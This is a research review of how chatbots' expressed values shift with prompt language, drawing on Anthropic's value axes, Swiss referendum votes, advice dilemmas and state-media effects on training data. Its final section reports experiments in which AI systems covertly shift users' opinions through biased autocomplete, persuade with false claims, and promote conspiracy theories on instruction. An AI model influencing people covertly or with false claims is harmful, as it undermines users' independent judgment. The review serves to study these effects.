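# When a chatbot's values change with the language: effects on users and ways to reduce harm

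## What does it mean for a chatbot's values to differ by language?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. A single model serves people in dozens of languages, and many of their questions have no one right answer. Suppose a woman is offered a better-paid job eight hours from her ageing parents and asks a chatbot whether to take it.

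One answer might begin with her career. The higher salary adds up over the years, she has outgrown her present job, and she can call home every evening. Another might begin with her parents: how much help they need now, who would be there if one of them fell, and whether she would regret the missed years more than the missed pay. Both answers are fluent and might end by telling her that the decision is hers, but they favor different choices because they put different things first. If the model tends to give the first kind of answer in one language and the second kind in another, its values differ by language.

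The example is invented, but its subject is realistic. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) put questions from the European Values Study, a long-running opinion survey, to language models in eight languages. Language affected the answers most on questions about work and family, such as whether people need a job to develop their talents and whether children have a duty to care for ailing parents. The study examined only model outputs and involved no users.

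### Value stances and language effects

A *value stance* is the position or priority among values that an answer expresses, either openly or through what it emphasizes. Some researchers measure only openly stated stances. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) treat "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" as calling for a stance, but not a question about the current immigration rate. They classify each answer as support, neutral or oppose, and define a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each label over 50 questions, with five answers per question. For example, a model's value on immigration might be 0.6 support, 0.3 neutral and 0.1 oppose.

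That method would miss most of the difference between the two answers about the job, since neither takes a side. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) counts any normative consideration "stated or demonstrated" in a response, which includes encouragement and caution.

The *prompt language* is the language the user writes in. A *language effect* is the change in the model's answer when only the prompt language changes. To isolate this effect, the translation has to keep the meaning, and neither version may include a *country label*, an explicit statement of where the user lives or comes from, that the other lacks. Chatbots also give varying answers to the same prompt in the same language, so one pair of contrasting replies is weak evidence of a language effect.

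### Tone, facts, competence and values

Answers in two languages can differ in ways that have little to do with values, most visibly in tone. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) separates what a model says from how it says it, a distinction that applies well beyond medicine. If a reply to the woman uses a formal pronoun and wishes her parents good health but weighs the same considerations in the same way, it differs only in tone.

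Factual answers can also differ by language. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that several fairly large models still answer trivia questions with noticeably different accuracy depending on the language. If a chatbot gives the woman different notice periods in two languages, she can look up which one applies to her, but she can't look up whether salary or parents should come first.

Differences in competence are harder to separate from differences in values. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, gave models the same school maths problems in 11 languages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, solved 79% of them in English and 53% in Japanese, which is clearly a gap in competence. But lower competence might also lead a model to leave the parents out of its answer to the job question, and a reader could easily mistake that omission for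 a career-first stance. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that answers to the same advice questions in six languages differed both in quality and in the cultural context they assumed.

The boundary between tone and values is blurry. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* gave the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. The difference is mostly tone if both replies list the same flaws and one is kinder about them. But a chatbot that leaves out a flaw to stay encouraging has put encouragement above accuracy, which is a value judgment.

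### How one model comes to hold several stances

Training begins by having the model predict the next word in a very large collection of text, given the words so far. After each guess, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. The prediction depends on all the preceding text, including the language it is in. After a Polish sentence about leaving home for work, the most likely continuation resembles what Polish writers have written on the subject, and the training procedure doesn't require it to agree with the most likely continuation in English.

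A model at this stage continues text and makes a poor assistant. Developers next train it on example answers, raising the probability it assigns to them. They then use *preference training*, which takes pairs of answers and adjusts the model to favour the one that people, or another model, marked as better.

The later stages of training, on example answers and then on preferences between answers, can change a model's stances, sometimes in ways the developers did not intend. *Value Drifts* followed models from the Llama and Qwen families through both stages. Training on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, pushed answers about immigration towards neutrality, while training the same starting models on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, pushed them towards support. Ordinary preference training then changed little, because the better and worse answers in the usual datasets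 took nearly the same stance. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers with contrasting values, preference training could shift the model's stances. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found a somewhat different pattern in Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. Its safety-related values rose after training on example answers and fell again after preference training. Both papers show that stances follow the training data, but neither compared languages, so it remains unclear how far this happens separately in each language.

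Chatbots' training data are unevenly split between languages. Takase and Honda estimated the mix by having models generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and counting the languages that came out. English makes up 43% of Common Crawl, a standard public copy of the web, but an estimated 73% to 92% of the training text of four widely used open models. Russian is second in Common Crawl, at nearly 10%, but makes up an estimated 1% or so at most of those models' training text. The method is indirect, but its ranking of languages for Llama 2 came close to the ranking in the real figures, which the model's makers published. Takase and Honda also found that scores on Japanese versions of general tests rose with a model's total training, while scores on Japanese culture rose with its training on Japanese text. Skill at maths seems to carry over from English better than cultural knowledge does. Stances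 may behave like cultural knowledge, but Takase and Honda did not test that.

The kinds of text available also differ by language. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a popular English web collection leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. Its multilingual counterpart has 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, and the text in such smaller languages is much noisier. Politics can also shape the text available for training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the influence of state-coordinated media through public training collections, pretraining experiments and commercial chatbots. They conclude that government control of the press already affects models' output. Their comparison across countries is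 correlational, so the evidence for a causal link comes more from the experiments.

Anthropic suggests that later training for consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of data, which could help explain why differences between languages remain. It does not yet know which properties of its data are responsible. A pattern that Labat and colleagues noticed also suggests that later training has uneven effects. Models gave nearly the same answer in every language on sexist hiring, same-sex parents and environmental taxes, topics close to the "harmlessness" that preference training aims for. Their answers on work ethic and family duty, which such training has less reason to address, differed by language. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on 24 questions, and Labat and colleagues leave the cause open.

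### Language is a poor sign of culture

Language is a poor guide to a user's culture, so a chatbot whose values change with the language is not necessarily adapting to that culture. Bui and colleagues point out that a medical question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) makes the same point about English and Portuguese. People in one place may also use several languages. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) describes Luxembourg, where three languages are official and the law uses French, so a resident's choice of language may depend on the task.

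Language carries some information about culture. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found that models scored 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesian culture in Indonesian than in English. But *CULEMO* (2025), a test of how people in different countries react emotionally to events, found that models were significantly less accurate when language was their only clue to the country than when the country was named.

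Switzerland allows a sharper test of whether models reflect the views of each language's speakers, because its German and French speakers vote differently on some issues and the government publishes ballot information in both languages. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, had models vote on 48 Swiss referenda and compared their German–French gaps with those of actual voters. The two sets of gaps did not correlate. With 48 votes, the test could have missed a modest correlation, but it found no evidence that the models' answers reflected the views of each language's speakers. Developers and researchers still use language as a proxy for culture, largely because every prompt has a language and few indicate where the user lives.

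### Three ways to measure a stance

Questionnaires are the simplest way to compare a chatbot's values across languages. Researchers take survey questions that professionals have already translated, ask the model to pick an option in each language and compare its answers. The main weakness is that the model's choice also depends on trivial features of the questionnaire. Labat and colleagues asked each question in 5,760 versions, covering eight languages, all 120 orders of the five options and small changes in formatting. Even the most consistent model gave its most common answer only 59% of the time. For that model, the order of the options was slightly more informative about the answer than the language was. But after the researchers adjusted for there being many more orders than languages, language was more informative for every one of the more consistent models.

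In dilemmas and votes, a model has to decide a concrete case. In *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), the model reads a conflict between values in one of six languages and rates how closely a given behaviour matches the choice it would make. Barmettler gave models the official Swiss ballot summaries in four languages and allowed only yes or no. Such choices are closer to real decisions than survey items are, and the two methods can give different results. Across eight models, a model's position on a political questionnaire did not predict its votes. But a forced choice leaves out the reasons and the emphasis, which is where the two answers about the job differ. The researcher also has to decide what a refusal means. Mistral's model refused 42% of the short Romansh ballots, and Barmettler shows that its apparent leaning in that language depends heavily on whether those refusals count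 as a no.

One way to compare a chatbot's values across languages is to label real conversations. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations across 20 languages, had Claude mark which of 339 values appeared in the replies, and compressed the marks into four scales, such as warmth against rigour. This method shows well which values the chatbot emphasises, but people writing in Hindi and in Russian ask different questions. Anthropic adjusted for task, topic and the values users expressed, though this is a weaker control than asking the same question in both languages. Part of a measured difference could also come from the model that does the labelling, because *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) found that models' accuracy in judging values varies by language, by as much as 26 percentage points for one model.

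### Effect size

Each method has its own scale, so researchers need a common unit to compare results. They usually use the *effect size*, written *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

Say raters score many answers to the job question from 0 (only career matters) to 10 (only family matters). Answers in one language average 5.5 and answers in the other 6.0, and in both the standard deviation is 2. Then

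*d* = (6.0 − 5.5) / 2 = 0.25.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average answer in the second language is more family-minded than about 60% of the answers in the first. A randomly chosen answer in the second language is more family-minded than a randomly chosen answer in the first about 57% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same half-point gap would give a *d* of 1, and the 60% would rise to 84%.

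Anthropic reports its scales in standard deviations, so a gap between two models can be read roughly as a *d*. On its scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 sits 0.24 towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 sits 0.14 towards deference, a gap of about 0.38. The standard deviation here measures how much conversations vary. Readers' opinions have their own spread and may not move at all, so a *d* of 0.38 between two sets of answers does not mean that readers' opinions will end up 0.38 apart.

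### From the model to the user

A language effect matters to someone only if four links hold:

1. The model expresses different stances in different languages.
2. A user meets the difference, by asking a question of that kind in one of those languages.
3. The answer moves the user or affects them in some other way.
4. The effect is good or bad for that user.

The second link is easy to overlook because the woman with the job offer probably asks in only one language, so she has no reason to suspect that the advice depended on the language. The third link covers *uptake*, the movement of her own values, opinions or choices towards those in the model's answer. It also covers effects that don't change her opinions, such as advice too vague to use. Uptake is not harmful in itself, since she might turn the job down because of what she read and be glad she did. Judging the fourth link therefore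 requires a view of what is good for her. People also disagree about this when they debate *consistency* (the same answer in substance in every language) and *adaptation* (a change in substance or manner to fit a culture).

Questionnaires, votes and labelled conversations provide evidence about the first link, and conversation samples provide some evidence about the second. The other two require evidence from people. Anthropic acknowledges that it has measured the values but not their impact on users. In medicine, where a wrong answer can do obvious damage, Bui and colleagues found no study that tested whether patients do better with consistent answers or adapted ones.

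## How much do a model's values differ between languages?

How much a model's values differ between languages depends heavily on the model and the question. When eight models voted on 48 Swiss referenda, one gave the same vote in all four national languages on 47 of them, while another did so on only 24. In an audit of nine recent models, all nine tended to answer questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nearly all the evidence here comes from model outputs. In one experiment, people judged which of two answers was more favourable, but none of the studies measured how users reacted.

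### What Claude emphasises in 20 languages

Anthropic made the largest measurement from real use. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations come from two weeks in May 2026. Anthropic kept those in which the user gave Claude a subjective task. It sampled about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7) and language (the 20 most common on Claude.ai).

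The study uses 339 value labels, condensed from 3,307 finer ones in *Values in the Wild*. That is still too many to compare one by one, so Anthropic looked for labels that tend to appear together. For example, replies labelled with warmth are often also labelled with encouragement and positivity, and less often with rigour and accuracy. A line from warmth to rigour can therefore summarise many labels, with each reply placed nearer the end that matches more of its labels. Anthropic found four such lines, or axes, and averaged the positions of the conversations in each language.

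| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages that lean furthest each way |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences; responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth to rigour | Positive framing, encouragement; accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth to brevity | Nuance, critical thinking; brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |
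| Candour to execution | Honesty, intellectual humility; results, optimisation | Dutch; Indonesian |

Languages differed most on the warmth and candour axes. Claude showed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic, through polite language, humour and praise for the person's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged an assumption, corrected a detail or asked for evidence. These differences are relative to the average conversation, so a reply in Hindi may still contain plenty of criticism.

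The woman with the job offer would be somewhat more likely to get a short reply that goes along with what she already prefers if she wrote in Arabic, and a longer one that warns her about a risk if she wrote in English. But the axes don't measure whether the reply puts the salary or her parents first. They mostly measure how Claude treats the user, which is only part of a value stance.

The averages for whole models give a sense of scale. Sonnet 4.6 sits 0.17 standard deviations towards warmth and Opus 4.6 sits 0.10 towards rigour. With a gap of 0.27, a randomly chosen Sonnet reply would be warmer than a randomly chosen Opus reply about 58% of the time. Anthropic calls the differences between models small relative to the variation across conversations, but it can still detect them easily because each language contributes more than 15,000 conversations, which keeps the sampling error of an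 average under 0.02 standard deviations. A difference between two languages can therefore be statistically reliable and still too small for any one user to notice.

Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after Anthropic adjusts for task, topic and the user's own values. Language accounts for only some of that 15%. The other 85% is variation the axes leave out, and it could well include differences between languages that matter to users.

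The candour axis is also hard to interpret because, according to The Decoder, candour and execution could both appear in the same conversation. A lean towards execution in Indonesian could therefore mean that Claude admits uncertainty less often, concentrates more on results, or both. Depth and brevity could also appear together, whereas more warmth tended to go with less rigour, and more deference with less caution.

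Sonnet 4.6, a model from the family under study, assigned the labels. If it labels ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth, the Hindi responses will score as warmer than they are. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but did not rule out some remaining bias. Claude also labelled the tasks, topics and user values that Anthropic used as controls. If those labels are wrong, some of the measured difference between languages could come from differences between users.

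Anthropic notes that the axes match people's existing impressions of the models, for example that Sonnet 4.6 is warm and Opus 4.7 hedges. This is mildly reassuring about the comparison between models, but it gives weaker support to the comparison between languages, because there are no established impressions of how a model varies by language to check the results against.

### Personal dilemmas, with and without a country label

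Labat, Ollion and Yvon found that language mattered most on survey questions about work and family, which Anthropic's axes barely cover. Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested advice on such subjects in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* He wrote ten dilemmas that each end by asking what the person should do. In one, which is similar to the case of the woman with the job offer, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad, but the parents are ageing and need regular support, and the extended family regards staying as a duty.

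Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the dilemmas for people from ten countries. Two other language models then scored every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, with family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Each dilemma came in up to four versions:

- English with no country label
- the local language with no country label
- the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India"
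- English with the same sentence

The best test of the language effect compares the two versions of the prompt that name the country, because they differ only in language. In the local language, Claude's answers were 0.14 points more collectivist than in English, while Gemini's were 0.14 points more individualist and GPT-5.4's were 0.09 points more individualist.

All three shifts are small, and the evidence that they are real is modest. If language made no difference, gaps at least as large as Claude's would occur by chance 1.7% of the time, Gemini's 3.4% and GPT-5.4's 9.7%. Because running three tests makes a chance finding more likely, a standard correction lowers the usual 5% threshold to about 1.67%. Claude's result is right at that threshold, and Gemini's misses it. Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 responds to the country but not the language. However, its shift is two-thirds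 the size of Gemini's and in the same direction, so the data don't clearly distinguish the two models.

The scoring could distort a comparison of the two versions without a country label, even though language is the only hint those users give of where they live. The instructions to the scoring models named the person's country, so the models scored the English baseline as advice to an American and the Hindi answer as advice to an Indian. The models' associations with each nationality could have affected the scores. The baseline also has only ten answers per model.

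With those reservations, the results from unlabelled prompts suggest that models partly infer the country from the language. Gemini's answers in local languages were clearly more collectivist than its English baseline (*d* = −0.75), but slightly more individualist than its English answers when both versions named the country. Claude and GPT-5.4 also shifted towards collectivism (*d* = −0.39 and −0.32), but their margins of error include zero. For every model, naming the country in an English prompt appeared to have a larger effect than changing the language, from −0.55 for Claude to −1.21 for Gemini. If that pattern holds, a model infers the user's culture from the language when the prompt doesn't name a country, but relies mostly on the stated country when it does.

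The models' answers stayed individualist despite these differences. One scoring model rated the average answer at about 4 out of 5 for individualism and about 4.6 for support of personal autonomy, so a shift of 0.14 changes little. A person who asked these models about leaving ageing parents would probably get advice centred on their own choice in any of the languages, with slightly more or less weight given to the family.

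There are other reasons to treat the study as suggestive. Google Translate produced the local versions, and a phrase such as "family obligation" carries connotations in Hindi that a direct translation can lose. The two scoring models' ratings had only a moderate correlation (0.58). Formal Hindi may also sound more deferential than casual English, regardless of the advice given.

### Swiss ballots in four languages

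Barmettler avoided some of these difficulties by using official translations and requiring a yes or no vote. Nine models received the Swiss government's short ballot summaries in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the German summaries, so the comparison covers the other eight models. The table shows how often each model voted yes in each language and how often it gave the same vote in all four, excluding refusals.

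| Model | Yes, French | Yes, German | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh | Same vote in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 50% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 52% | 45% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17% | 6% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 54% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
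| Llama 4 Maverick | 54% | 65% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 19% | 17% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

Language hardly affected how GPT-5.4 and Claude voted. Llama supported almost every proposal in Italian and about half of them in French. Mistral's support was 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure is based on about 28 votes because the model refused so many ballots. Counting every refusal as a no would lower it to about 48%, still far above the German figure.

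Llama and Mistral were also the only models whose share of yes votes differed between languages by more than chance would explain. The other models also changed votes between languages, but no language made them clearly more likely to vote yes. DeepSeek changed its vote between languages on almost one ballot in five, yet its share of yes votes stayed between 54% and 60% in all four languages, so its switches in the two directions must have roughly cancelled out. An average across many questions would hide these switches, but two neighbours who ask DeepSeek about the same referendum in different languages could get opposite answers.

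A high consistency score can also be misleading. Grok voted against nearly everything in every language. Random votes with the same share of yes votes in each language would still match across all four on about 61% of ballots. Claude split its votes about evenly, so its score of 93.8% is much more impressive than Grok's 83.3%.

GPT-5.4's votes in German matched the actual referendum results 97.9% of the time. Barmettler considers the possibility that it memorized many of these results from its training text, which would lead it to vote the same way in any language even without a consistent position on the issue. He compared votes from before and after the models' release and found no significant drop in how well they matched the results, but the sample after release is small. Memorization can't explain why Mistral's and Llama's votes changed with the language, because it should make answers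 more alike.

The study doesn't show how much of the inconsistency comes from language and how much from any change of wording, because it did not test paraphrases within a language. It asked each question once, with the models' randomness set to the minimum. It did vary the amount of information, from the short summary to the full booklet with arguments on both sides, and models kept the same vote across those versions 81% to 96% of the time. These rates aren't strictly comparable with those for consistency across languages, since one set covers three versions and the other four. Still, Mistral and Llama changed their votes far more often between languages than any model did when given more text.

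Refusal rates also varied by language. Gemini refused 98% of the short ballots in German and 54% in Romansh, but adding the full text in German cut its refusals to 13%. Grok refused more often when the text was longer. It refused 50% to 73% of the longer ballots in French and 22% to 27% in German, compared with fewer than 9% of the rest. These refusals have no obvious political or cultural explanation.

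### Answers about governments, and a cause for the difference

The differences between languages are erratic on the ballots but much more regular on questions about authoritarian governments, where there is also evidence about the cause. Six linked studies in Waight and colleagues' *Nature* article of May 2026 trace how state-controlled newspapers influence chatbot answers. China is the main case because its government scripts some news articles that many outlets then print, which makes the text easy to recognise elsewhere.

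Waight and colleagues first searched CulturaX, a public multilingual collection of training text derived from Common Crawl, for documents that share many five-word sequences with scripted news or with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. More than 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%, which they put at about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. State-coordinated text is therefore most common in the documents from which a model would learn how people write about the government.

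The makers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what the models had memorized. They gave models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media and checked whether the models produced the rest. Models did so for 3% to 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases from the general Chinese web. The companies therefore probably trained their models on such material, but the test doesn't show that it changed any answer about politics.

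Researchers tested the causal link between training documents and a model's answers by giving Llama-2-13b, an open 2023 model from Meta, additional training on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on as few as 6,400 documents of state-coordinated media, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when both were prompted in Chinese. Scripted news had a stronger effect than other state media, which had a stronger effect than ordinary Chinese web text. Because the researchers controlled the additional training, the difference has to come from the documents.

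The extra training also made answers in other languages more favourable, especially in languages with similar writing systems. So state media in one language can influence a model's answers in another, and comparing answers between languages will miss any influence the languages share.

Nine people compared translated pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which had come from a Chinese prompt. For questions about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For questions about other subjects, the result was close to 50%. A general tendency to sound more positive in Chinese would have affected both sets of questions, so it is unlikely to explain the result for China.

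The researchers then had language models judge the answers to a larger set of questions. The Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus (Fortune, 2026). The result also held for questions that real users had asked and extended to questions about Russia and North Korea.

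These percentages measure how often one answer is more favorable to China than the other, but not by how much. A model would score close to 100% whether its Chinese answers were all slightly more favorable or all propaganda. The comparison also doesn't show which answer is more accurate, since English writing about China has its own slants.

Asking a model the same question in two languages can show that the prompt language changed the answer, but not that state media is the reason. For commercial models, the evidence for that explanation combines the language gap, the signs of memorised text and the effect of extra training on Llama. The argument is strong because these findings are consistent with each other, but nobody has removed state media from a commercial model's training data and checked whether the gap closes.

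The last of the six studies covers 37 countries, each home to most speakers of one of its official languages. The researchers used 6,051 prompts to ask about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in that language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers in its language were to its government, compared with the English answers. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little, and in a few cases those in the local language were slightly less favourable. This result is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth, in the amount of text online and in much else that could affect a model.

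### The same audits on newer models

The models in the *Nature* article were old by the time it appeared. Messing, a co-author, says the audits ran in 2023 and 2024, and they covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. He therefore led a replication on newer models, published on a companion website.

*Model Audit*, that site's page on Chinese and English, covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered 828 questions about six countries in both languages. The team translated the answers so that a panel of six language models could judge them all in the same language. Every model still tended to answer more favourably about China in Chinese, and Messing reports that newer models tend to be even more positive in Chinese than older ones. This is good evidence that the problem has persisted across several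 generations of models. However, the team checked its own finding, and four of the six judges were also among the nine models tested.

The replication also treats refusals differently. In the original study, a refusal usually lost to a proper answer in the other language, which could widen or narrow the gap. The replication drops any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.8%, so their results leave out many questions, which are probably among the most sensitive. Exact comparisons between the old and new percentages are therefore unreliable.

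DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap. Its Chinese answer about China was more favourable than its English one in only 59% of comparisons. But its English answers left little room for a larger gap, because they already described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy" and its legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". *Cross-Model Audit*, another page of the companion site, compares different models within the same language and places every combination of model and language on one scale. V4 Pro is the most favourable to China in both languages, with odds of winning a comparison about 40 times those of the average combination. A small language effect can mean that a model repeats the same slant to everyone, and such a model would score well in an audit that measured only consistency.

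The pattern across countries also persisted. Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries between press freedom and how much more favourable the local-language answers are. The countries fall nearly on a line, and the less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers tended to be favourable compared with the others. But each point averages the answers to many questions, which removes most of the noise that a single user would meet. *Cross-National Audit* reports about 135 questions per country and refusal rates that again varied widely, from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

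Newer models also complete far more of the state media phrases from memory, though part of this increase may come from changes to the test. *Memorization Evidence* reports that the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much, which gave them more chances to produce a match. Both changes applied equally to phrases from the general web, so they don't undermine the finding that newer models still complete state media phrases at least as often as general web phrases.

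### Whether the differences match real populations

There is only weak evidence that a model's values are closer to those of Hindi speakers when it answers in Hindi, or to those of Russians when it answers in Russian. If they were, the language effect would be a rough form of adaptation.

On the Swiss ballots, the models' gaps between German and French did not track those between German- and French-speaking voters. Barmettler estimated a slightly negative correlation (−0.23). The differences between models also suggest that the language gaps don't reflect voters' views. Llama approved 94% of proposals in Italian, which no other model did, and it is hard to think of anything about Italian-speaking Swiss that would explain this. Barmettler attributes such swings to how each model processes each language.

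Jeripity Venkata compared the models' advice with answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, divorce and obedience. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores, with the largest gap for Nigeria, at 1.85. Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey, and he suggests that the models learned an outdated image of the country. The models tended to give more individualist advice for countries with more individualist survey scores, but with only ten countries, the correlation (0.37 to 0.42, depending on the model) could easily be due to chance.

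These gaps depend on converting survey answers into scores on the same five-point scale, and the conversion looks doubtful. Japan's score for religion is exactly 5.00, the end of the scale, which under the paper's formula would require every Japanese respondent to have given the same extreme answer. The scale probably exaggerates how far Japan is from the other countries, and therefore the apparent error in the models' advice. The questions are also an imperfect match, since the study uses attitudes to divorce as a proxy for attitudes to arranged marriage. The study does show that models advise people from very different countries in much the same way, but it is less reliable on how far that advice is from what people in each country believe.

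The work on state media gives a more convincing reason to expect a mismatch. A model learns from what people publish in a language, and a government that controls the press controls much of that text. A model could therefore describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese even if most Chinese speakers privately disagreed with its answers.

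## Do people take on the values and opinions of the AI they talk to?

People often move towards a position a chatbot argues for, at least for a while. In a large British experiment, one conversation with an AI that openly argued for a policy raised agreement with that policy by about 13 points out of 100. In another experiment, a chatbot that argued covertly over eight weeks of ordinary use moved opinion by about one point. Researchers know much less about what happens when a chatbot only gives advice and its values show in what it emphasises.

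In the experiments in this section, people talked to a model or wrote with one. Nearly all of the experiments used a single language, usually English, so they can show how strongly a model's stance affects users, but not whether the effect is stronger in one language than in another.

A chatbot's values and opinions can influence a user in several ways, and one can happen without the others. The woman with the job offer might change her *opinion* on a specific question, such as whether the state should pay for the care of old people. She might change her *moral verdict* and judge leaving ailing parents to be more wrong than she did before. Her *value priorities* might change, so that she gives achievement more weight relative to duty in many of her decisions. Or she might change her *behaviour* and turn the job down.

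### Opinions on specific questions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the British experiment, part of a series with 6,923 participants. People rated how far they agreed with a stance on UK policy, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Relative to that group, the AI persuaders moved opinions by about 13 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8.

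The AI seems to have beaten the debaters by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message, against their 54, and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

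A model can also persuade people toward either side of a question. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models discuss a conspiracy theory with Americans who were unsure about it. Belief rose substantially when the researchers told the model to argue for the theory and fell substantially when they told it to argue against it. A later correction undid the rise. So a slanted answer can persuade people even if a better-supported answer exists.

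*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and people were about equally persuasive. The difference was only *g* = 0.02, where *g* is *d* corrected for small samples, but the results varied far more between studies than chance would explain. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and newer models have done better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported two experiments with 19,145 participants, in which seven recent models outperformed standard campaign adverts. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

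The samples in the meta-analysis represent the rest of the world poorly. All seven studies recruited from online panels, mostly in the United States, and Hölbling and colleagues searched only for papers in English. There is a little evidence from elsewhere. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, where conversations with AI had effects several times larger than those of typical political adverts. The Polish voters presumably used Polish, and if so, this kind of persuasion doesn't depend on English.

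The effect also depends on whether the user already agrees with the chatbot. In the experiments in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots that argued against people's views made them less confident in those views for up to 21 days, while chatbots that argued for their views had no detectable effect. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, similarly found that among 83 people preparing for a discussion, those whose chatbot opposed them changed their opinions more, even though they trusted it less. A career-first answer might therefore have little effect on a woman who already puts her career first, and more on one who was leaning towards putting her parents first.

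### Influence without an open argument

In most of these experiments, the model openly argued for a position. A chatbot whose stance depends on the language doesn't disclose that stance to the user, so experiments on covert influence are more relevant to this report.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 participants on an AI tool that suggests the next words as people type. In the first, people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions of about 24 words that they could accept or ignore. The researchers had set up the suggestions to favour the tests. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the views of people who used the tool ended up nearly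 half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the tool's position than the views of people who wrote alone.

A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less. Writing with the tool therefore had an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves. One explanation is that people adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, but that can't fully explain the effect if people who accepted no suggestions also changed their opinions. About 30% of the tool's users accepted none. Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too, but Williams-Ceci's own comment is only that the average shift appears with those people included.

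In the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could see how each person's opinion changed. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, the opinions of those who used the tool shifted towards the position it was biased towards, while the control group's opinions did not shift.

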